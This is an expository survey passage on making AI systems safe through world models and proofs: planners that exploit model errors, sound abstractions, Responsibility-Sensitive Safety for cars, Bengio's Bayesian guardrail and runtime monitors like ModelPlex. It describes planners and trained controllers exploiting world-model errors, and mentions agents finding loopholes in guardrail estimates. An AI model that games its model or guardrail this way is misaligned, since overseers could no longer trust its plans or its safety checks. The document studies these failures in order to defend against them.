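Today's world models are much better, but planners still exploit them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that search for actions leading to a goal shown in a picture. The most common method draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, draws 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a physics simulator, which stood in for the real world.

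In a task called Wall, the agent has to go through a door into another room. The success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the model predicted that the plans kept getting closer to the goal. The final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that the planner had solved at some point. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 percent of the problems solved earlier, and in the other six it failed on at most 8 percent.

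The model's predictions barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Methods for detecting unfamiliar situations scored at most 0.63. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 percent but made no difference on the cube task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. A verifier using the same model could have correctly proved that the failing plans reach the goal in that model.

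More search can help when a plan fails because the search missed a better one. Jia and colleagues examined failed plans to see whether the model or the search was at fault. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, the model rated a known solution above every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, so the search had failed to find it. In a set of robot-arm tasks called Metaworld, the model never rated the known solution highest. Averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. A search four times as large improved real outcomes only where the search had been at fault.

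Jia and colleagues attribute failures on Wall mainly to the search. They and Tian and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because a model can overrate the selected plan and still give a higher rating to a real solution that the planner never tried.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitable errors are almost unavoidable in principle. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. If the set of available policies is rich enough, every model is exploitable unless it ranks them all correctly or rates them all the same. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and the misranked policies might differ only slightly.

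A second theorem limits how large the misranking can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and the planner looks about 100 steps ahead, so it can earn at most about 100 points. To ensure that the model never favors one policy by more than a point when the other is actually better by more than a point, the model's error must stay below about one in 10,000 for every state and action. This bound still holds when plans are chosen because the model rates them safe, since it limits the largest error instead of the average one, but that also makes it hard to establish.

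### Repairing the model where planners exploit it

Several teams retrain the world model on the situations that the planner or controller using it steers toward. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains on the planner's own trajectories. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers inside a video model, then updated the model with data from the improved controllers. They also started many of the imagined runs close to the critical moment, so that errors had less time to build up. The success rate rose from 51 to 80 percent on a real robot arm and from 16 to 29 percent on a second, less precise arm.

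In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that robot controllers often still worked well on the real robot even after learning nonsensical actions that exploited errors in a video model. They suspect that the situations that would trigger those actions rarely arose in reality. But if training went on too long, the score in the model kept improving while real performance got worse. They recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training.

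Tian and colleagues change the planner rather than the model. They train a small network to infer actions from the predicted states, and penalise plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 percent and added at most about 3 percent to planning time. But the penalty also relies on a learned model, and the planner now searches for plans that score well on it too.

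All these repairs start from real or simulated trials in which failure does little harm. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two runs generated by the model looks more realistic, focusing on situations where the model is uncertain. With 1,600 such comparisons, the accuracy of a model of small mazes rose from 88 to 97 percent, although a program that knew the mazes made the comparisons instead of people. People can easily see that a robot has passed through a wall, but they would find it much harder to notice that a model has mispredicted how a market will react.

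### Replies from proponents

A sound over-approximation avoids the optimiser's curse, because a proof about it holds for the real system however the planner found the plan. In the example with 1,000 plans, the model's errors could only raise the estimated risk, so even the plan with the lowest estimate would be rated just above 10 percent and would not look safe.

Choosing plans by the model's safety ratings works only if the model is sound for every plan the planner might consider. If the model leaves out a real danger for one plan in 1,000, a search through 1,000 plans has a 63 percent chance of including such a plan. The missing danger makes that plan look better than it is. Bounds from conformal prediction have a similar weakness, because plans selected by a search are not comparable to the ordinary runs used to calculate the bound.

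Proponents also argue that worlds may be easier to model than policies. Suppose a developer wants to show that a chess program can't lose within n moves. Human testers can only try the strategies they think of. The developer could instead train a network to model the rules of chess, measure how often the network is wrong, and prove that, under the learned rules, no sequence of opposing moves beats the program within n moves. The rules are much easier to learn than good play, and they still apply in positions the program has never seen.

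The argument is convincing for worlds with short, exact rules, because a model of such a world can have very few errors. But proponents acknowledge that a planner might target the errors that remain. The model's measured error rate is only an average. If the model is wrong about one position in a million, a planner that examines ten million will encounter about ten errors and favour any that make its moves look safer.

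The world model can also be more complex than the policy. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller had 1,088 parameters, while the networks that modelled the game had more than six million. The comparison is a little unfair because the controller relied on those networks to process what it saw. Still, dodging a fireball seems much simpler than predicting everything the monsters will do. The same may be true for an AI system that deals with people, because the people in its world model are at least as complicated as its own policy.

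Developers can also limit the planner's search. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps a robot's candidate plans close to its usual behaviour, because implausible actions produce errors that a planner can exploit. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual results on one simulated task, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. These limits work, but they give up some of the benefit of a capable planner, which comes partly from finding plans nobody has tried.

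Pessimistic estimates have a similar drawback. In the example, adding 10 percentage points to every estimate would make the claim about the winning plan roughly accurate. But a developer who accepts at most 1 percent risk would reject almost every plan, including those with no risk. A more selective approach adds a large penalty only where the model is uncertain. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say this works in some settings but discourages exploration and limits how well a system copes with new situations. This approach also requires a reliable measure of uncertainty, which Tian and colleagues did not find in the models they tested.

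### A difference of degree

The verified controllers had also been through selection. Ivanov and colleagues trained the racing controllers in simulation, and the aircraft's taxiing network learned from flight-simulator images. Training is a search because it adjusts a network's weights until the network does well in the model. Developers select again when they discard controllers that fail verification, and Ma and colleagues rewarded their controllers during training for being easy to verify.

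The racing car's training never included missing rays, and its crashes don't show that training favoured exploiting errors in the model. This is a milder problem than the one in Doom, where exploiting the simulator's errors raised the agent's score, so training favoured it. The verified racing controllers did well when the reflective surfaces were covered, so they had not come to depend on conditions that never occur in reality.

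General AI systems will probably search more options across a wider range of actions, and developers will replace them often. A world model accurate enough for one system may not be accurate enough for a more capable successor, even if neither the model nor the world has changed.

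## Conservative modelling: proving safety for many possible worlds

A planner can exploit a model only if the model classifies some dangerous plan as safe. Conservative modelling tries to prevent this by over-approximating everything that could really happen. The resulting model may predict poorly. For example, it may show only that the cart will be somewhere within a metre of the mark in a minute, but that bound is enough for the safety proof.

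### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that includes everything the original system can do. For example, the repaired controller moves the cart back by half the sensor reading. If the sensor can be wrong by up to ten centimetres either way, a cart at position x moves to somewhere between x/2 − 0.05 and x/2 + 0.05 metres. We can replace the infinitely many positions with three labels: "near" (within half a metre of the mark), "far" (between half a metre and a metre) and "out" (more than a metre).

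A near cart ends its next step at most 30 centimetres from the mark, so it stays near. A far cart ends at most 55 centimetres away, so it is either near or far. Neither label leads to "out". This proves that a cart starting within a metre of the mark never leaves that range, whatever the sensor does within its limit.

The three-label model is too crude to prove that the cart gets close to the mark. It allows the cart to stay far forever, although the real cart is always near after two steps.

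In symbols, let f(x) be the set of positions the cart can reach in one step from x, let L(x) be the label of x, and let g(ℓ) be the labels that the model allows after ℓ. The abstraction is sound if

L(x′) ∈ g(L(x)) for every x and every x′ in f(x).

The model then allows every run of the cart, written as a series of labels, because the condition carries over from each step to the next. So if no run in the model reaches "out", no run of the cart does.

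Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general definition, which covers probabilistic systems and lets one state have several labels. They write it as f # a ⪯ a # g, where f is a step in the real system, g is a step in the model, a attaches the labels, and # means "followed by". Taking a real step and then labelling the result must never produce anything that labelling first and then taking a step in the model would exclude.

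For the cart, f includes the ten-centimetre limit on the sensor's error, which still has to come from measuring the sensor.

### Ways to widen a model

The sensor error in the cart's model is a bounded disturbance, like those in reachset conformance. Bounded disturbances are a good way to model sensors, motors and wind, but they work less well for people, because human behaviour seldom stays close to a prediction.

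To model human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a list of possible actions without probabilities, which they call a nondeterministic model. If ten pedestrians at the kerb might each wait, cross or turn back, the verifier has to prove safety for all 59,049 combinations. People can still read and check the list of actions. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, since an accurate one would amount to a general AI system.

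Often modellers know a probability roughly. A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey a version that replaces the exact probabilities with a set of possible ones, such as an interval for each. The calculation treats the choice from this set as the move of an opponent, called nature, who wants the system to fail. For safety, the worst-case chance of harm h(s) from a state s satisfies

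h(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) h(s′) ],

where U(s, a) is the set of probability distributions over next states s′ that the model allows after action a.

Suppose a plant can cool a tank with either of two pumps. The best estimate of pump A's failure rate is 2 percent, but the records are so sparse that anything from 1 to 10 percent is possible. Pump B's rate is about 4 percent, and certainly between 3 and 5. A planner that relies on the best estimates picks A, while a robust planner picks B because B's worst case is 5 percent instead of 10. Planning for the worst case counteracts the optimiser's curse, but only if the true rates lie inside the intervals.

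Results also depend on whether nature can choose each probability separately. Suppose a boat crosses a lake and returns. An easterly wind delays it on the way out, and any other wind delays it on the way back. The wind is easterly with an unknown probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. The expected number of delays is p + (1 − p), which is 1 whatever p is. But if the model gives each leg its own probability in that range, nature can choose 0.9 for the way out and 0.1 for the way back, which gives 1.8 expected delays. This is still a valid upper bound, but a loose one. Modellers often accept the looseness because independent choices, which Suilen and colleagues call rectangularity, usually make the worst case much easier to compute.

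Sets of probabilities can also represent Knightian uncertainty. If nobody can justify a single figure for the chance that a competitor copies an AI system's trading strategy, the model can include every probability from 0 to 30 percent, and the verifier calculates the highest resulting chance of harm. The specialities of the teams in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme include imprecise probability, the mathematics of such sets. Ammann lists more than twenty theory projects in the programme, but ARIA has cancelled an £18 million call to develop the machine learning that was meant to build on them. Modellers can use the theory to describe a set of possible worlds, but they still have to decide which worlds belong in it.

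### What caution costs on the road

Wider assumptions make it harder to act usefully. A car travelling at speed v, which starts braking after ρ seconds and then slows at b metres per second squared, needs a distance of vρ + v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), the assumptions about ρ and b change the result a great deal:

| Assumed reaction time and braking | Distance needed to stop from 20 m/s | Highest speed that allows stopping within 43 m |
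|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 6 m/s² | 43 m | 20 m/s |
| 1 s, 3 m/s² | 87 m | 13 m/s |
| 1 s, 1 m/s² (ice) | 220 m | 8 m/s |

A proof based on any of these rows would be mathematically correct, but one based on the first row doesn't apply on ice. A proof based on the last row applies on both ice and dry roads, but a car that kept that row's distance everywhere would hold up traffic when the roads are dry. If the model also includes total brake failure, no distance is enough, and the car can be proved safe only if it stays parked.

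In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) show that the problem does not depend on ice. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot rule out a collision if any of them might swerve into it. They write that avoiding this situation altogether "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

### Agreeing on what is reasonably foreseeable

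Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose to assume only what a careful human driver would. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. A car following another must keep a distance of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b_r is the least it will brake afterwards, and b_f is the most the front car will brake. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car has to respond by braking at b_r or more. When the gap first becomes too small, the rear car still has just enough room to stop, so it either restores the gap or comes to a halt without a collision. Repeating the argument for every such episode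 proves that it never hits the car in front.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) carried out a proof of this kind in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and transferred the proof to executable code. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS avoids modelling how other drivers think by treating each vehicle as a black box that keeps to a contract.

The contract assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_f. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the rear car responds in half a second without accelerating and then brakes at 6 m/s². If b_f is 10 m/s², the required gap is 23 metres. If b_f has no limit, the gap grows to 43 metres, because the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger b_f makes the assumption true more often and the driving more defensive. They want regulators to settle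 the values.

RSS also weakens the safety specification by requiring only that the car not cause an accident, so accidents caused by others remain possible. Even this requirement is only partly formal. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the claim about responsibility is not strictly a theorem, because the underlying principles have no formal definition.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what the formula requires on real roads. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a half-second response time, the required gap ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has unlimited grip. A typical dry-road combination needs about 40 metres.

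Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. A rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the rear car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² while the front car brakes at 5 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 3.3 metres, but the cars touch unless the gap is at least 3.75 metres. The original proof had assumed that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car might. Koopman and colleagues repaired the formula after noticing this case.

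Other failures come from the environment. A boulder can stop the front car faster than any brakes could, and a lorry can spill a load of slime eels across the road. Koopman and colleagues argue that choosing "worst" values that hold only with some probability merely hides the problem. But they also warn that trying to cover every possible hazard would make driving impractical. They write that if cars assumed a child was about to run out from behind every parked vehicle, the result would be permanent gridlock.

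Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice, and prove safety separately in each. The car can then keep a 40-metre gap on a dry day and slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. The proofs become much more useful, but they now depend on the car recognising which region it is in, which Koopman and colleagues treat as a matter of probability.

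The car industry has partly standardised the assumptions. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the minimum "reasonably foreseeable" assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider. An overview of the draft (IEEE, 2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

The overview states the limits as symbols, such as a maximum sideways speed v_max, without giving numbers. It identifies only two precedents in regulation. German rules let an automated car assume that the vehicle in front slows by at most 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency. Studies of pedestrians report a wide range of speeds to choose from. One study of people at a crossing found an average of 1.5 m/s, while others give a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across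 a junction, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A person ten metres from the car's path would reach it in nearly seven seconds at 1.5 m/s and in less than one second at 12.4 m/s.

According to IEEE (2026), eight companies currently vote in the working group: Aurora, Denso, Fortellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. An amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and types of road user, and a separate guide helps developers choose values. The standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee overall safety, according to IEEE's *WG*, the group's official page. It would therefore not cover the missing laser rays that made the racing car crash.

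Agreeing on an assumption has practical benefits, though it doesn't make the assumption true. Everyone can see the limit, researchers can compare it with traffic records, and a court can ask whether a driver exceeded it. Traffic law also pushes people to behave as the model assumes. Few other parts of society have such precise rules of conduct or so much data on whether people follow them.

### The most cautious plausible theory

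In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use data to narrow the set of possible worlds, whereas a fixed set stays equally wide however much evidence arrives. They start with a collection of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Each theory has a prior weight, which reflects how credible it is before any data arrive. Its posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the observed data.

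They compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could go against that member, but if the committee acts on the highest risk that any member predicts, the true risk cannot be higher. Real theories are not equally credible, so the method uses only those with enough weight.

To decide which theories qualify, sort them from the heaviest to the lightest. A theory is plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every action:

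true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory,

provided that α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight.

Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the risk of some action under them is 0.1, 1 and 40 percent respectively. If α is 0.2, the third theory's weight is too low for it to be included, so the bound is 1 percent. If α is 0.05, the third theory is included and the bound rises to 40 percent. The weighted average of the three risks is 4.4 percent.

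The proof works because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. If w is the true theory's weight, the expected value of 1/w never rises as data arrive, so the chance that w ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The true theory remains in the plausible set as long as w stays above that level. The argument doesn't need independent observations, so it also covers an agent whose actions determine what it sees.

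All this requires the true theory to be in the collection with a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and two wrong theories. Suppose one theory says the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and the other says it lands tails 90 percent of the time. After three more heads than tails, the first theory has more than 99.8 percent of the weight. A later run of tails moves nearly all the weight to the second, and the weights keep swinging forever. Now suppose that harm occurs if the next two tosses differ. Both theories put this risk at 18 percent, but it is actually 50 percent. Choosing the more cautious theory doesn't help, because both underestimate the risk.

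### An exploding gambling machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depends on ten hidden values, each 0 or 1, so there are 1,024 combinations, all equally likely at the start. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the agent does best with high payouts that stay below the threshold. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and before each one a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a set limit. They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

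| How the guardrail estimates risk | What happened |
|---|---|
| From the true theory (a cheat, for comparison) | Almost no explosions with a strict limit, many with a limit of 10 percent |
| By averaging over all theories | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent ones with a loose limit |
| From the worst plausible theory, α near 0 | Few explosions, but it blocked almost every arm, so payouts were low |
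| From the worst plausible theory, medium α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| From the worst plausible theory, α near 1 | Frequent explosions |

Even an agent with perfect knowledge is unsafe if its risk limit is too high. If it accepts a 10 percent risk on each of 25 pulls, it has a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

The theorem was of little practical help in choosing α. Each combination starts with a weight of 1 in 1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee needs an α below about 1 in 20,000, which makes the guardrail extremely cautious. When α is above 1 in 1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. In the experiment, the estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually produced an underestimate.

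The true combination was always among the 1,024, so the experiment tests how well the method works when it is unclear which theory is right, but not when all of them are wrong.

Keeping several theories has a clear advantage when the data cannot distinguish between them. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. A method that selects only one theory might choose the second and ignore unrecorded harm. If α is small, the plausible set is very likely to contain both, so a system that uses the set can avoid tampering with the records, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

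Bengio and colleagues list several open problems. Exact posterior weights usually take too much computation, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and an agent might learn to find loopholes in the network's estimates. The search for the most cautious theory also has to run before every action. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

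### Scientist AI

Bengio has since developed this approach into Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is given the data. Other software uses the predictor as a guardrail and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much.

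Two features of training are meant to keep the predictor honest. The training data separate "someone claimed that x" from "x", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, which removes one incentive to manipulate people.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

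probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Among untrained predictors that fit the training objective equally well, at most a share R are dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most C. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The 2026 paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is modest because nothing in training favours those underestimates.

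The theorem measures harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior, not by what would actually happen. Bengio and colleagues state that it does not establish whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. A predictor trained only on hallways without reflective surfaces could make such a mistake by predicting that laser rays almost never go missing. The guardrail also relies on a single posterior probability, like the averaging guardrail on the gambling machine. In the example with three theories, it would use a probability of 4.4 percent, even though the probability under one credible theory is 40 percent.

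*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) also objects that a prediction can change the outcome it describes. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the run that brings it down. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor can treat the release of its own answer as an event and predict what follows, without training ever rewarding it for those effects. This resolves the logical difficulty, but the predictor must then accurately predict how people respond to its answers, which is among the hardest things to model.

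*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes Engineer AI as a companion to Scientist AI. Engineer AI would make the safety case for a system once, while building it, whereas Scientist AI would check each use as it happens. The paper concedes that both depend on a world model, because any proof of safety depends on the world.

### Who shows that reality lies inside the set

For the cart, an engineer can answer this by testing the sensor and looking up how the manufacturer built it. For cars, companies and regulators choose limits that they can compare with physics and traffic records. In the Bayesian version, the theorem takes the answer as a premise, so nobody shows that it is true. More data will only reveal which of the listed theories predicts best, without adding any new ones to the list.

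Supporters could use a prior that gives some weight to every theory that fits in a computer program. It then seems very likely that one of them is true, or close enough, but the more theories share the weight, the less the true one gets. If its prior weight is one in a trillion, a 95 percent guarantee needs an α below one in 20 trillion, and the plausible set then admits some very unlikely theories. Data will eventually eliminate those that predict observations badly, but not a theory that fits every observation so far and differs from the true one only in predicting that some untried action would be a disaster. A guardrail that allows for all such theories would forbid anything new.

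Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more optimistically, that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world that allows such planning must be predictable enough to model. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is too chaotic, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a model broad enough for a proof. A planner only has to predict the results of the plan it follows, while a sound abstraction has to cover every plan the system might choose.

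The two versions also differ in how easily people can discover that the real world is outside the set. A single recorded stop at 11 m/s² disproves the assumption that cars never brake harder than 10, and a following car could detect it within a fraction of a second. No comparably simple observation would disprove the assumption that the true theory is on the list, and as the coin shows, a system can be almost certain of one theory on the list even when all of them are wrong.

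## Checking the model while the system runs

If a car's sensors detect the vehicle ahead braking harder than the model allows, the car can often still slow down in time to avoid a collision. This suggests that a model need not be right everywhere if the system detects departures from it early enough to reach a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest adding a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether observations still fit the model, and a backup that takes over if they don't.

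To build such a monitor, engineers identify the conditions the safety proof relies on and write a test for each. The monitor runs the tests on every new observation and switches control to the backup if any test fails.

### Turning a proof into a test

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) works out what such a monitor can guarantee. Its running example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller measures the level at least once every T seconds and then sets the flow f. A negative flow drains the tank, at no more than 1 litre per second. In the model, the controller may choose any flow from −1 up to (m − x)/T, because even the largest can't overfill the tank before the next measurement.

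A real tank may have a leaking valve or an extra inflow. Checking for an overflow would be useless, because by then it is too late. Mitsch and Platzer instead check each pair of successive measurements against the model. If the level was x and is x⁺ after t seconds at flow f, the monitor tests whether

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T,  x⁺ = x + f t,  0 ≤ t ≤ T,  x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

If all of the tests hold, the step is consistent with the model. A theorem prover derives the tests from the model and proves them correct.

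The first theorem is that the system is safe now if it started in a state the proof covers and every pair of successive states has passed the test. So the model only needs to have matched the system's behavior in this run so far, not in general. But the theorem doesn't cover the next step, in which a valve might fail.

Two further tests therefore run before a command takes effect. The controller monitor blocks any command that the verified model doesn't allow, so even an unverified neural network can propose flows. The prediction monitor checks that the system will stay safe until the next measurement even if reality departs from the model by up to a stated amount δ. For a tank with up to δ litres per second of unplanned inflow, this means

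x + (f + δ)T ≤ m.

If a 10-litre tank holds 9 litres and T is two seconds, the model allows an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. With a δ of 0.05, the limit drops to 0.45. Mitsch and Platzer stress that safety guarantees are impossible without some bound on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without one, the monitor can still detect departures at the next measurement, but the response is only a best effort.

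In a simulation of a tank with measurements every two seconds, the controller monitor blocked an unsafe command at 4 seconds. At 12 seconds an unplanned inflow of 0.05 began, and the model monitor detected it at the next measurement, early enough for the backup to keep the tank from overflowing. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an older scheme for switching to a reliable controller. ModelPlex derives its monitors from the verified model, proves them correct, and checks the whole model, not just the control decisions.

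No real sensor is exact, so the test x⁺ = x + f t would fail constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore widen the model to allow for sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the flow, and prove safety again. This is over-approximation, with the added benefit that an alarm may reveal a margin that is too small. Modellers also have a reason to avoid overly tight margins, because these cause false alarms in the monitor.

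In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on a robot and tested it on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining assumption was the model of the physical surroundings, which the monitors checked as the robot ran.

### Faults that the readings don't show

A monitor compares the model's predictions with sensor readings, which may be wrong. It would have caught the runaway cart at once, because a first reading of −0.1 lies outside the starting positions that the proof covers. But it could miss a sensor error with the repaired controller, which moves the cart back by half the reading. If the sensor reads ten centimetres low, the cart settles ten centimetres to the right of the mark, while its readings halve at every step, as the model predicts. The monitor doesn't detect the offset because it cancels out when one reading is compared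 with the next. If the cart had to stop within five centimetres of the mark, it would fail without triggering an alarm.

A second sensor of a different type would expose this fault. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state, but engineers still have to describe how the readings relate to the state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about monitors that work with events instead of numbers. To test the rule "no patient has had a bad reaction", such a monitor needs something to turn doctors' notes into a yes or a no, and errors in that translation can make the monitor's result wrong.

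### Choosing assumptions that sensors can check

In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019), who also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, proposes designing the assumptions so that they can be monitored. The method starts from the system and searches for conditions on its surroundings under which it is safe. These conditions should be as weak as possible and quick to check, and they should stop holding early enough for the system to respond before harm occurs.

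In Seshia's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second beside a lane of slow cars, any of which might pull out. It needs 40 metres to stop and has about a metre of sideways clearance. Seshia concludes that it can avoid a collision as long as the nearest car drifts sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next one at less than 0.5, whatever the others do, because they are beyond the braking distance. LiDAR can check these speeds every few milliseconds without a model of what the drivers intend.

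These limits appear too loose. Seshia allows two seconds for stopping, which is how long the car would take to cover 40 metres without braking. Braking evenly to a halt over that distance takes four seconds, long enough for a car drifting at only 0.25 metres per second to move a metre. If the second car were near the end of the braking distance and drifted at 0.4 metres per second, the monitor would raise no alarm and the cars could collide, because monitoring can't correct a mistake in deriving the conditions.

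Seshia finds such manual reasoning tedious and wants software to do it. For a simplified road divided into squares, an algorithm treats the surroundings as an opponent and maps every way the opponent could force a violation. It then looks for a set of opponent moves, each at least a chosen number of steps before the violation, such that every route to a violation includes at least one of them. In one example, a car has to keep another car in view while a third may block the view. The algorithm found three moves to watch for, each giving a human driver one step's notice to take over. Seshia acknowledges that the method is hard to scale up and that its sensor model is highly simplified.

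A car also can't check that it is clear of every object, because there may be objects that nobody has listed. Seshia substitutes the weaker property that, for the next two seconds, the car will stay clear of every object its sensors detect. This is enough only if the sensors detect everything that could hit the car in that time. A LiDAR with a range of 300 metres may detect all of these objects on an open road.

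### Detection rates, delays and false alarms

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested monitors for the assumptions behind proofs about neural network controllers, using simulations of a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. One monitor estimated the probability that the system was in a condition the proof covered, and the other checked whether recent observations fitted the equations of motion and the sensor model.

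When the assumptions failed, only 18 percent of the car's runs and 6 percent of the underwater vehicle's were safe. Multiplying the two monitors' outputs gave a warning signal that scored 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the vehicle at separating safe from unsafe runs, where 0.5 is guessing. This signal is useful, but it gives far weaker assurance than the proofs whose assumptions it checks. The monitor for the equations and sensor model, which targets model error, was the less reliable one. It scored 0.76 for the car and 0.68 for the vehicle at detecting whether its own assumption held, compared with 0.99 and 0.83 for the other monitor.

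A monitor that runs ten tests a second also needs a way to limit false alarms. One method is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the model, at odds that would be fair if the model were right. The monitor raises an alarm if the gambler's wealth reaches £20. If the model is right, the gambler's expected wealth never rises, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses a threshold of 20 in this way.

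Such limits on false alarms have held in experiments. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) covers 148 cases in which the environment fit the model, with 300 runs each, and the false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit in every case. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also reports false-alarm rates below its limit, at most 11.4 percent for one monitor and 3.5 percent for another.

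Keeping false alarms rare delays detection. If the valve sticks 1 percent of the time in the model but 3 percent in reality, even a gambler who correctly bets on 3 percent needs more than 220 operations on average to reach £20. By then the valve has stuck about eight times. That may be acceptable if a stuck valve only wastes water, but the evidence would come too late if each failure could kill someone.

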